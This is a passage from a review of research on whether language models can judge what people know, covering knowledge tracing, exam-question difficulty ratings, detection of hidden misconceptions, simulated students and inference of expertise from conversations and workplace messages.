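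Without any special training, Llama predicted whether pupils would answer correctly with 64 per cent accuracy, about five points better than always predicting "correct". Its AUC was well above any in FoundationalASSIST. It had no question text, so it must have relied on the names of the skills or on the pupil's record. The test kept the natural differences between strong and weak pupils, so a pupil's past success rate would have helped predict the next answer. This is modest evidence that an untuned model can infer a person's general level from their past answers.

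Hooshyar and colleagues counted how often each model's estimate of a student's knowledge moved the wrong way, such as falling after a correct answer. The untuned Llama did this 50.1 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned version 45.3 per cent, and deep knowledge tracing 40.6 per cent. The researchers praise deep knowledge tracing's updates as stable and pointing in the right direction, which is generous given that error rate. Bayesian knowledge tracing with the parameters in Maya's example never lowers its estimate after a correct answer.

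*Next Token Knowledge Tracing* (Norris, Gal and Bulathwela, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of language models. The researchers wrote out each pupil's history as text, with the full wording of every question and its answer options, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 to continue it with the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". During training, they counted only errors on those outcome words, so that the model wouldn't also be learning to write mathematics questions. They used 1.9 million answers from nearly 40,000 pupils on Eedi's platform and kept a tenth of the pupils for testing. The version with 3 billion parameters predicted 78.9 per cent of answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.90. Four neural tracing models scored between 63.2 and 68.9 per cent, and the same Llama without fine-tuning scored 66.8 per cent.

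Naming the concept that each question tested improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy the most, from 69.2 per cent with question numbers alone to 76.8 per cent. Adding the full text of the question raised it to 78.9 per cent. The text also helped with questions the model had not seen. When the researchers held back ten questions during training, the fine-tuned model did as well on those as on familiar ones, while the ordinary tracing models did worse on the new ones.

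The model was ahead of the tracing models from a new pupil's first answer, before there was any record of her work, so part of its lead must come from judging the questions. Its predictions then improved quickly as her record grew, which suggests it was also learning something about her. The study doesn't separate the two contributions, so the lead doesn't show that the model understood the pupils better.

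The margin reported by Norris and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the Eedi comparison. Their fine-tuned Llama-1B beat the tracing models by more than eight points, whereas the one in the Eedi comparison, which was also given question text, finished slightly behind the tracing models there. Weak baselines may explain part of the difference. The deep knowledge tracing model in the Norris study scored 63.2 per cent on data where 62.3 per cent of answers are correct, so it had barely learned anything, while the Eedi version scored more than five points above always predicting "correct". A weak baseline can't explain why the fine-tuned model in the Norris study did so well. That result comes from a single dataset and needs repeating on others before anyone relies on the size of the margin.

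An approach that requires less computation keeps the tracing model and gives it a language model's *representation* of each question, a list of numbers that partly captures the question's meaning. So far this has added little. The top entry in the Eedi table uses this approach and beat its nearest rival by 0.1 of a point. Norris and colleagues added question representations to one of their tracing models, and its accuracy rose from 68.3 to 68.9 per cent. The full text had added 2.1 points to their fine-tuned Llama, so replacing the text with a fixed representation seems to lose much of the benefit.

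### Tracing what someone knows from a conversation

A chatbot has no graded answers from the bookkeeper, only what she has written. The closest equivalent in education is a tutoring conversation. Alexander Scarlatos, Ryan Baker and Andrew Lan applied knowledge tracing to such conversations in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024), treating each of the tutor's questions as a small test. GPT-4o marked the student's replies as right or wrong and labelled the skills involved, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 then predicted whether the next reply would be right.

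Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, combine this approach with item response theory. They ask Llama-3.1-8B to describe the student's ability in one word and measure how much more likely it is to answer "GOOD" than "BAD". The difference serves as the student's ability, θ. The same procedure with "HARD" and "EASY" gives the difficulty of the tutor's next question. The item response formula turns these two numbers into the probability of a correct answer, using one discrimination value for all questions. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to make these probabilities match how students actually answered. A tutor can see whether the model predicts a wrong answer because the student is weak or because the question is hard.

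On 393 real conversations from Eedi's platform, this method reached an AUC of 0.653, compared with 0.649 for the earlier dialogue method and 0.562 for the best conventional tracing model, which used only skill labels and right-or-wrong marks. The words of a conversation therefore carry a little information that the marks leave out. However, a language model supplied the marks, so the predictions were partly checked against another model's output. The method reached a higher AUC of 0.766 on a second set of conversations, but GPT-3.5 played the students in those.

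Without fine-tuning, students' own words may not help a language model predict their next answer at all. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems in a tutoring program. GPT-4.1 read a student's latest remark and estimated the probability that she would get the next step right. Its AUC over 630 steps was 0.528, which was indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt also included the problem, her earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the AUC rose only to 0.572.

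GPT-4.1 also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36 per cent of the steps right, but its estimates averaged 69 per cent, and 83 per cent with the additional information. When it had to answer yes or no, it was right 54.0 per cent of the time with the shorter prompt and 52.5 per cent with the longer one, while always predicting failure would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. Ten students are too few to show how general this is, but Hinds found that human experts were also too optimistic, underestimating how long novices would need. The model's imitations of the students suggest a reason. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a step-by-step solution that connected glucose to hydrogen.

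### The strongest model tested

The untuned models discussed so far were small, open-weight or more than a year old. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, which seems to be the most capable model with published results of this kind. The researchers gave it profiles of 15 pupils from the FoundationalASSIST data, showing each pupil's recent attempts and accuracy on every skill, and asked it to pick the answer that pupil had chosen. The options were the pupil's own answer and the three that other pupils gave most often. GPT-5.4 was right 61.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 51.2 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned it on 200 pupils' records and then on each pupil's own.

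All of these scores are well above the 25 per cent that random choice would give, but 70.6 per cent of the pupils' answers were correct. A program that ignored the profiles and always chose the right answer would therefore have scored 70.6 per cent, more than any of them. GPT-5.4 can presumably solve most middle-school problems, so it lost marks by predicting mistakes. On at least 9 per cent of the questions, it must have predicted an error that the pupil did not make. Llama and GPT-4.1 had overestimated students, whereas GPT-5.4 predicted that pupils would make mistakes but was poor at predicting when.

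The same study shows individual differences more clearly in chess, where two players of equal strength may choose different moves from the same position. Yang and colleagues tested predictions of 30 players' moves. Maia2, a program trained on human games, considers a player's rating but not personal habits, so it is a good baseline for the typical player at a given level. It predicted 45.4 per cent of the moves. GPT-5.4, given a summary of each player's past games, predicted 23.2 per cent. Small models fine-tuned on each player's own moves predicted 51.5 per cent, though they also received Maia2's suggestions, which GPT-5.4 did not. Players' past games therefore seem to contain information beyond their level, but a summary in the prompt was not enough for GPT-5.4 to use it.

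No published test of this kind appears to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Their greater skill at mathematics is not in itself a reason to expect much better predictions, since GPT-5.4 would have scored higher by solving the problems than it did by predicting the pupils' answers. A fair test would give the newest models ordinary, unbalanced records with the full question text, and compare their predictions with those based on each question's average result and those of a trained tracing model.

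## Judging what people find hard and where they go wrong

A chatbot explaining something to a bookkeeper has to estimate how many people know a fact such as that website certificates expire, because it has no table of average results for the things it might explain. When it has only two lines of her writing, its guess about whether she knows the fact will depend mostly on that estimate.

Item response theory shows how much a prediction about one person depends on judging the question's difficulty correctly. With a discrimination of 1, a person of average ability has an 82 per cent chance of answering a question of difficulty −1.5 correctly and an 18 per cent chance on one of difficulty 1.5. For someone one point above average, those chances rise only to 92 and 38 per cent. A model that mistakes the hard question for the easy one will therefore be badly wrong about a person's chances, even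 if it has judged her ability perfectly.

### Rating exam questions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on questions from four exams, using difficulty figures based on real test-takers' results. Each model saw a question with its correct answer and rated how hard it was. The score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the real difficulties, so only the order of the questions matters. Guessing without any information means giving every question the same rating, which counts as a score of 0. The table also includes two results about the models' own answers, explained below.

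| Exam | Questions | Ratings, average model | Ratings, best model | Models' own errors | Hardest third that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.39 | 32.2% |

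GPT-4.1 did best overall, with an average of 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The models overestimated the students, because their ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale. They also agreed with each other more than with the students, which limits the gain from pooling their ratings. On SAT mathematics, averaging the ratings of the 14 best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker models lowered it again.

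In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) found much the same with ten models and 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The best rank correlation was 0.37. Every model rated the questions too easy on average, and OpenAI's o3 was off by about three points on a ten-point scale. A program that gave every question the exam's average difficulty had a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than any model's. That comparison is a little unfair, since the program used the true average, which the models weren't given. But the model with the smallest error, a small Llama at 1.40 points, had a rank correlation of only 0.10, so its error was small mostly because its ratings were near the middle.

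Brant and colleagues also told four of the models which country the students came from. The ratings changed only a little, and not consistently. In Nickerson's terms, these models seem to have had trouble both with the default picture of other people and with adjusting it.

The most recent model in these rating studies is GPT-5.4, which Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* on 217 reading and writing questions labelled easy, medium or hard. It called 57 per cent of the hard questions easy and fewer than 5 per cent of them hard. Its accuracy was 37.3 per cent, and always answering "easy" would have scored 35.5. GPT-4.1 reached 61.8 per cent with its best settings, and a much smaller model trained on labelled questions reached 63.1. (The two research teams overlap and the questions seem to be largely the same SAT set, so this isn't independent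 confirmation of Li and colleagues' result.)

Both teams blame the curse of knowledge. The direction of the error fits, since a model that finds everything easy might well expect students to find it easy too. But the weakest models had the worst rank correlations, with Llama 2-7B averaging 0.04, and GPT-4.1 did best although it could answer about nine in ten of the questions itself. Much of GPT-5.4's error also seems to come from a general tendency to rate questions as too easy. Tullis and Feder, writing about people, distinguish calibration, which is getting the overall level of difficulty right, from resolution, which is telling which questions are harder. GPT-5.4's calibration was very poor, but its resolution was mediocre and only moderately worse than GPT-4.1's, with a rank correlation of 0.40 against 0.50 for GPT-4.1 at the default settings.

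### What a model can learn from its own mistakes

Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's failure to answer a question is a clue that people find it hard, as a person's failure is. They had the 21 models answer all the questions, treated them as a class of students, and used item response theory to calculate how hard each question was for them.

The "own errors" column shows how well the models' errors matched difficulty for people. Li and colleagues conclude that these errors are an even worse guide than the models' stated ratings. This holds for a good model such as GPT-4.1, whose ratings were better than the errors on all four exams, but the average model's ratings did about as badly as the errors.

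The errors contain so little information because there are so few of them. At least 19 of the 21 models correctly answered each of about 500 medical questions, roughly three quarters of the total. Counting failures can therefore sort those questions into only three levels of difficulty (none, one or two), whereas the real figures came from more than 300 medical students per question. A single strong model's errors contain even less information. GPT-5 answered 94.6 per cent of the medical questions correctly, so its results only separate about 36 questions it failed from about 630 it solved, and don't show which of the 630 a student would find hard.

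The models' ratings also only weakly predicted the models' own errors, with an average AUC of 0.56. GPT-5's ratings reached 0.67.

Asking the models to answer as a weaker student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.4 per cent on SAT mathematics and rose from 97.6 to 97.8 per cent on reading and writing.

Asking models to play a student affected their ratings more, but any single role helped some models and hurt others. When Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings from four prompts (no role, weak, average and strong student), GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to random errors cancelling out, not to any insight into students. Wang and colleagues found that the weak-student prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7 to 49.0 per cent but slightly lowered GPT-4.1's. The prompt made GPT-4.1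 much better at identifying hard questions and much worse at identifying easy ones, as would happen if it simply rated more questions as hard.

A model that gets some questions wrong may be more useful for predicting what people find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), Acquaye, Huang and colleagues used 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils. When they asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real percentages. It isn't clear why direct ratings did so much worse here than on SAT mathematics. They then had ten open-weight models each simulate a class of 300 pupils at four skill levels, and counted how many simulated pupils got each question right. Averaged over the ten models, the results had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with those of real pupils, depending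 on the grade. Three of the best models together reached 0.75 to 0.82, though choosing models after seeing their results inflates that figure.

The best simulations came from Google's Gemma models. The versions that did well could solve between 72 and 83 per cent of the questions, while Llama-3.3-70B, which did relatively poorly, could solve 92 per cent. This fits the saturation explanation, since the Gemma models had real failures for the simulation to draw on. Training on question features can also give good estimates of difficulty. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) describes a neural network whose inputs include a language model's count of the solution steps and likely misconceptions in each question. The network's estimates correlated at about 0.78 with real difficulty on questions it had not seen.

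The simulated classes were much worse at predicting which mistakes pupils make. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on between 31 and 47 per cent of questions. Guessing among only the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time on four-option questions and a quarter of the time on five-option ones, so the weaker simulations did no better than chance. Acquaye and colleagues give a lower chance rate of 20 to 25 per cent because they count the right answer as one of the possibilities.

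### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Recognising a mistake in someone's written explanation should be easier than predicting one, which requires working out what the person might be thinking. It is hardest when the mistake leads to the right answer. Suppose a pupil works out (−8) − (−5) by ignoring the signs, taking the smaller number from the larger, and putting a minus sign in front because both numbers are negative. She gets the correct answer, −3. But the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

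Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, looked for right answers that rested on a misconception among 20,964 answers to 15 questions on Eedi's platform. Pupils had given a short explanation with each answer, and expert raters had labelled the reasoning. Only 343 answers, or 1.6 per cent, fit this description, and 61 of them were in the test set.

Two small models fine-tuned on this data caught fewer than 58 per cent of the 61 cases, although they were almost perfect at recognising misconceptions behind wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6 per cent and correctly accepted 94 per cent of the sound explanations. Llama-3.1-8B also caught 83.6 per cent, but it accepted only 55.3 per cent of the sound explanations. Because there were only 61 cases, Gemini's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 91 per cent.

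Hidden misconceptions are so rare that Gemini's false alarms would outnumber the real cases it catches, even though its false-alarm rate is low. Out of 1,000 typical answers, about 600 are right for sound reasons and 16 are right but hide a misconception. Gemini would catch 13 of the 16 and wrongly flag 36 of the 600, which is nearly three false alarms for each misconception caught. Imran and Bulathwela put the figure higher, at 4.3, apparently because they apply the same false-alarm rate to pupils who answered wrongly. Letting Gemini think for longer didn't help. Its average score across the kinds of answer fell from 87.6 to 86.2 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance.

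In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela let the models reply that an explanation was too brief to judge, and gave them a description of the expected method. Gemini 3 Flash now identified 70.5 per cent of the hidden misconceptions and marked another 18 per cent as unclear. Gemma 4 identified 83.6 per cent but also wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the pupils whose reasoning was sound, or about eight false alarms for each misconception it found. Without the description of the method, Gemma's detection rate was the same, but its false alarm rate rose to 25.4 per cent. The data came from the same platform and again included 61 hidden misconceptions, so the two studies shouldn't count as separate evidence.

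I think these results are good evidence that models judge people better when they can see the person's reasoning. The pupil with the bad rule and the pupil who understands subtraction both answer −3, so the answer alone can't distinguish them. Knowing the question does help, since two of the 15 questions account for 71 per cent of the hidden misconceptions. A program could catch all of those cases without reading any explanations by flagging every right answer to the two questions, but it would also wrongly flag everyone who had understood them, which Gemini mostly avoided doing.

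Mistakes are still harder for a model to find when the final answer is right. Imran and Bulathwela also gave Gemini 400 faulty solutions to competition problems, which another model had written. Gemini found the error in 93.5 per cent of the solutions with a wrong answer and in 83 per cent of those with a right one.

A person's words help a model only if they contain the relevant reasoning. That may be why GPT-4.1 gained so little from the chemistry students' remarks that Borchers and colleagues recorded, which were often fragments. The pupils on Eedi's platform had explained their answers in writing, and the models only had to judge that reasoning, not predict what would come next.

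### Can a model play someone who knows less?

A model has to set aside its own knowledge to judge what a reader doesn't know. Researchers can test this by having the model play a person with limited knowledge and checking whether it stays within those limits. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls these limits an epistemic boundary. The boundary specifies what a simulated student can use at a given moment and which misconceptions and gaps cause their errors.

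Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models playing a character keep to the limits of what that character has heard or understood. In one scene, the model plays a character who knows no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. The model itself can read the Spanish. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different hidden object and place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that mentioned the scene's own facts and subtracted the share that mentioned the twin's.

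When speaking as a character, the 11 open-weight models revealed what the character couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and what the character couldn't hear at 72 points above it. Yet ten of the 11 correctly answered, in at least 87 per cent of the scenes, that the character did not understand the foreign speech. In one reply, the character said that she couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot anyway. The same gap between recognising what a person knows and applying it appears in the example of Mary's mouldy crisps, but there the model predicts what she will do instead of speaking for her.

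Newer commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within one point of guessing, and Claude Opus 5.5 within about five. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, but at 3 points with more reasoning effort. Some models leaked more when Zhang changed the layout and wording of the scenes without changing what the character could hear. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, went from 0 to 21 points. Leaving the secret out of the model's input stopped the leaks altogether.

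To judge what the bookkeeper would find hard, a model would have to set aside what it learned in training, and nobody can withhold that knowledge from it. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian ten- or eleven-year-old who may not always answer correctly. The real pupils got 68.7 per cent of the questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5 per cent. Random guessing averaged 37.8 per cent, but the spread of its scores across simulated pupils was closer to the real pupils' spread than any model's was.

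Balog and Bakken then enforced a limit by having the model note at most four facts from the text and taking the text away before it answered. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this cut the gap between its average score and the real pupils' from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. But the model still didn't find the same questions hard as the pupils did. The correlation between question difficulty for the model and for the pupils was 0.30, whereas random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because true-or-false questions are easier for pupils and guessers alike. Another group of real pupils reached 0.90. Keeping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose them, which also suggests that the method lowers the score without reproducing what a child would miss. When the model saw the question before choosing two facts, the correlation was somewhat higher, at up to 0.46, but most of the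 gap in average scores remained.

In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program, rather than the language model, to decide whether a simulated student answers a question correctly. They broke SAT algebra into 864 small pieces of knowledge and gave each simulated student a probability of having mastered each one. For each question, the program draws at random which of the required pieces the student has, which determines whether the answer is right. The language model only writes an explanation to match. Simulated students scored between 44 and 85 per cent, depending on how much they were supposed to know, while three models that simply played the same students never scored below 96.8 per cent. However, the study used no real students' records, and the scores follow from the probabilities that the researchers chose. The method can keep a simulated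 student within set limits, but it doesn't identify the limits of a real student.

An explainer only needs to predict what a student will get wrong, and An and colleagues found that models are somewhat better at this than at playing the student. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played a struggling student, it got 96.8 per cent of the questions right. When it acted as a teacher predicting the same student's answers from a list of her skills, it predicted she would get 86.5 per cent right. An earlier study by Lu and Wang, which An and colleagues cite, had more success with this kind of prompt. Its simulated students got 85.2 per cent right on topics listed in the prompt as mastered and 11 per cent on topics listed as confusing. So a model can sometimes predict failure when it is told what confuses the student, but a chatbot usually has to work that out for itself.

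## Estimating a person's expertise from what they write

A chatbot that has no list of what confuses a user has to infer it from what the user writes. Most researchers who study this problem ask the model only to estimate the user's level of expertise, such as novice or expert, and not to identify particular gaps or misconceptions.

### Signs in the text and how they mislead

Technical terms are the most obvious sign of expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that expert users of an AI assistant wrote longer messages with more jargon than novices did. A language model also judged the experts' messages to be more expert, using a method that Palta and colleagues had developed for the logs of Microsoft's chatbot.

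But people can use a term without understanding it. The bookkeeper might paste the code from her browser's warning, NET::ERR_CERT_DATE_INVALID, into her question, while a web engineer with the same problem might write "the shop's cert died, what now?" A model that counted technical terms would wrongly rate the bookkeeper as more expert. Jargon also depends on how people want to come across. Authors at lower-status universities use more of it in their dissertation titles than authors at higher-status ones. In experiments, people in a low-status position used more jargon even in live conversation, because they worried more about how the audience would judge them and less about being clear.

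Experts and novices may also describe the same need differently. A novice shopping for a camera might say that she wants to photograph birds in flight, while an expert would ask for fast autofocus. Naming the right attribute requires some knowledge of cameras, but an expert may still choose to describe the use because it tells the seller more about what she is trying to do.

The kind of question matters too, since someone who asks what a term means probably knows less than someone who asks how to apply it. A computer science student who asks how to prevent "starvation" in a queue of tasks must already know that low-priority tasks can wait forever. But experts sometimes ask broad questions. One student who self-identified as an expert asked a chatbot for everything it knew about two ways of scheduling tasks. GPT-4.1, which saw only the text, classified the writer as a novice who wanted an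 overview.

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested how much a model can infer about a person's expertise from a single question. They had GPT-4o judge each question five times, choosing one of five expertise levels or "unknown". They measured agreement between the runs with *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. With a simple prompt, kappa was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28 per cent of the time on the first set and 83 per cent on the second.

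The experiment doesn't show how often GPT-4o was wrong, because the questions came from exam datasets and had no real askers to check its estimates against. Consistency doesn't require insight either, since a program that always answers "novice" is perfectly consistent. Cao and Huang count the frequent "unknown" answers against the models, which seems harsh because an exam question doesn't reveal who is asking it. The asker could be a student copying from a worksheet or a professor who wrote the question.

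### Shopping conversations

A fair test of these signs needs real people whose knowledge has been measured. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) collected 515 conversations between shoppers and an automated sales assistant about bicycles, digital cameras, laptops, running shoes and smartwatches. Each participant read a short story about someone's needs, such as a volunteer who has to photograph distant birds on uneven trails. The story described a particular product without naming it, and participants earned a reward if they found that product through the assistant. About a third of them found it.

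The participants also took a knowledge test of 30 statements about the product type. Kostric and colleagues classed those who scored below the 20th percentile as novices, those above the 80th as experts, and the rest as intermediate. A model then read each conversation and predicted the participant's level. The researchers tried GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 with three kinds of prompt, each with and without solved examples, and fine-tuned two smaller models on 310 of the conversations.

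GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 got between 21 and 49 per cent right, depending on the prompt, and the fine-tuned models got about 52 per cent. A program that always answers "intermediate" should get about 60 per cent right, because the cut-offs put about that share of people in the middle of the three levels.

A program that always answers "intermediate" would do badly on macro-F1. Its F1 would be 0.75 for the intermediate level (precision 0.6, recall 1) and zero for the other two, an average of 0.25. Most of the models beat that, but so would a program that answered at random in proportion to the levels' actual shares, 60 per cent intermediate and 20 per cent for each of the others. Its F1 for each level would equal that level's share, an average of 0.33.

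| Predictor | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "intermediate" | about 60 | about 0.25 |
| Random answers, 60% of them "intermediate" | about 44 | about 0.33 |
| Random answers, 80% of them "intermediate" | about 52 | about 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3, prompt with the best macro-F1 | 41.7 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt with the best macro-F1 | 41.7 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.3, prompts with the best accuracy | 49.0 | 0.357 or 0.356 |
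| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 52.4 | 0.353 |
| Llama 3-8B, fine-tuned | 51.9 | 0.286 |

The best models therefore score only about 0.05 higher on macro-F1 than random answers. ModernBERT strongly favoured "intermediate", and its scores are close to those of a program that gives that answer four times in five without reading the conversation. With about 205 conversations in the test set, differences this small could be due to chance.

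The three rows for guesses assume that the test set had the same 20-60-20 split as the whole group, which Kostric and colleagues don't report. Tied scores at a cut-off could enlarge the outer groups, and the random choice of test conversations could shift the shares by a few points. Always answering "intermediate" would do worse than ModernBERT only if the middle group fell from 60 to below 52.4 per cent of the test set. That is possible, but unlikely to happen by chance alone in a random sample of this size.

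Llama's mistakes were mostly between neighbouring levels, which Kostric and colleagues see as encouraging. On a three-level scale, though, the only larger mistake is confusing a novice with an expert. Any mistake about an intermediate person is off by one level, and so is any wrong answer of "intermediate".

### How little the wording differed

The models may have done poorly because the conversations contained little evidence of expertise. Experts mentioned more specific attributes per conversation than novices did (9.0 against 6.8) and described intended uses slightly more often (5.4 against 4.6). Attributes made up 62.6 per cent of the experts' descriptions and 59.8 per cent of the novices'.

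Most of this difference comes from length. Experts wrote about 185 words on average (10.7 messages of 17.3 words), while novices wrote about 138 (9.9 messages of 14.0 words). Both groups averaged roughly 4.9 attributes per 100 words, so experts wrote more, but not in noticeably more technical terms. Length is a poor sign of knowledge because some people are just talkative. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that verbosity, language proficiency and personality could all affect how people write.

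By a rough calculation, the attribute counts would do little to help a judge tell experts from novices. Kostric and colleagues don't report how much these counts varied between people, but the number of preferences per conversation, a similar count, had a standard deviation of 5.0. If attribute mentions varied as much, then in a random pair of one novice and one expert, picking the person who mentioned more attributes would identify the expert about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Comparing only the bottom and top tenths of participants (5.9 attributes against 10.1) raises this to about 72 per cent, but most users aren't at the extremes.

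Particular words separated the groups somewhat better. Experts were more likely to write "brake", "motor" or "autofocus", and novices "comfort", "recommend" or "look". But "zoom" and "stability" were typical of camera novices, who may have picked up those words from the assistant, which explained its recommendations using terms such as optical zoom and image stabilisation. The stories also gave every participant a set of needs to describe, which probably made their messages more alike than those of people shopping for themselves.

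Signs of expertise can also appear too late to help a chatbot. Novices and experts both began by describing how they would use the product, and their wording diverged only later. One laptop expert first asked for something good for editing gaming videos, then for several HDMI ports, then went back to describing use and asked for something that could handle demanding tasks, and finally asked for a more powerful graphics processor. The opening message would have given a model no reason to suspect expertise, and the bookkeeper's chatbot has to choose its starting point after a message like that.

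### Rating oneself and taking a test

Kostric and colleagues found that shoppers' ratings of their own knowledge were a noisy and systematically biased guide to their test scores, so they used the test to set the expertise levels. Experts were only slightly more likely than novices to find the right product in the game (36.3 per cent against 31.9 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Finding a hidden product also takes patience and luck, so the weak link between test scores and success reflects the game more than the test.

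Products may even be a favourable case for self-ratings. *Objective and subjective knowledge relationships*, a meta-analysis of consumer research, reports that people's self-rated knowledge matches their actual knowledge more closely for products than for other things. The match was also closer when people compared themselves with an expert instead of an average person. Someone rating her knowledge of website security could easily be less accurate than a camera shopper, especially if she doesn't know how much there is to know. If she misjudged herself, a model that estimated her knowledge correctly would count as wrong in a study that relied on self-ratings.

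### Seven years of Slack messages

More text might make up for the weakness of individual signs. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) used 27,188 messages from a company's Slack workplace chat, written by 43 people from 2017 to 2024. Of these people, 27 took part in the evaluation. The researchers wanted to help employees find the right colleague to ask about something.

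For each person, a model listed the technologies, methods and other specialist terms in their messages and marked each as known, maybe known or unknown. It could also consider the channels the person had joined, to cover things they had only read. The researchers averaged these marks across channels. Participants then rated their own knowledge of each term from 0 to 100, without seeing the model's estimate.

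| Model | Average error (points out of 100) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| o3 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 | 30.0 |

Watanabe and Ishimaru conclude that the models can estimate people's knowledge meaningfully, though not in fine detail. This is hard to verify because they don't report how the self-ratings were distributed or how well a constant guess would score. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 100 in steps of five. If their ratings were spread evenly, always guessing 50 would be off by about 26 points on average. Only the two Gemini models would clearly beat that guess, and the three OpenAI models would do worse than it.

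The ratings probably weren't spread evenly, since people tend to know something about the terms they use at work. If they lay evenly between 60 and 100, a constant guess of 80 would be off by 10 points on average, less than half of the best model's error. But if most people rated themselves near 0 or near 100, a constant guess would do very badly, and the models' errors would look respectable.

The three-level scale may also have reduced the models' accuracy. If "maybe known" counts as 50 and "known" as 100, both answers are 25 points off for a person who rates herself at 75, although averaging over several channels can produce values in between. Two models that interpreted the messages equally well would have different errors if one answered "known" more readily than the other.

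A more serious limitation is that people rated only terms that a model had found in the logs, so the study can't show how much of their knowledge the models missed. It also doesn't test whether a model can detect that someone has never heard of something, which it would need to do to decide what to explain.

Having more messages helped little. The number per participant ranged from 3 to 10,819. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to make larger errors about people with very few messages, but beyond that its accuracy didn't improve systematically, even with more than ten times as many messages. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages are greetings or arrangements that reveal nothing about expertise, and that people know things they never discuss on Slack. The models that read pupils' records in FoundationalASSIST also didn't improve with longer histories, even though those records contained only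 relevant answers.

In one message in the logs, the writer advises colleagues to search for earlier research by combining keywords with the names of conferences, and lists several. The message is fairly good evidence that the writer knows the field, but much weaker evidence of what the colleagues who read it know. A model therefore shouldn't assume that a channel's members know everything posted there.

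### Typing as a sign of expertise

Text alone can't distinguish someone who understands a term from someone who copied it, but how the person typed it might. ExPerT, a 2026 system, estimates expertise from the wording of a question, the timing of each keystroke and the number of corrections. In its study, 40 university students spent 25 minutes on each of three topics: molecular symmetry, task scheduling in operating systems, and accounting for companies that own other companies. They asked a chatbot 1,270 questions in total. Before each question, they rated their familiarity with the topic from novice to expert, and the study treated these ratings as their true levels.

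The students in this experiment were likely to copy jargon because their printed instructions contained terms such as "bargain purchase gains". One student typed several phrases from the accounting instructions into a question. GPT-4.1, the model behind ExPerT, judged the student to be a novice, partly because the student had pressed backspace 39 times on the word "accounting".

Fluent typing can also mislead. A chemistry student who asked about infrared and Raman activity typed smoothly, and GPT-4.1 rated the student as proficient when given only the keystrokes, but the student's own rating was "beginner". When given both the words and the keystrokes, GPT-4.1 correctly rated both this student and the scheduling expert who had asked for everything.

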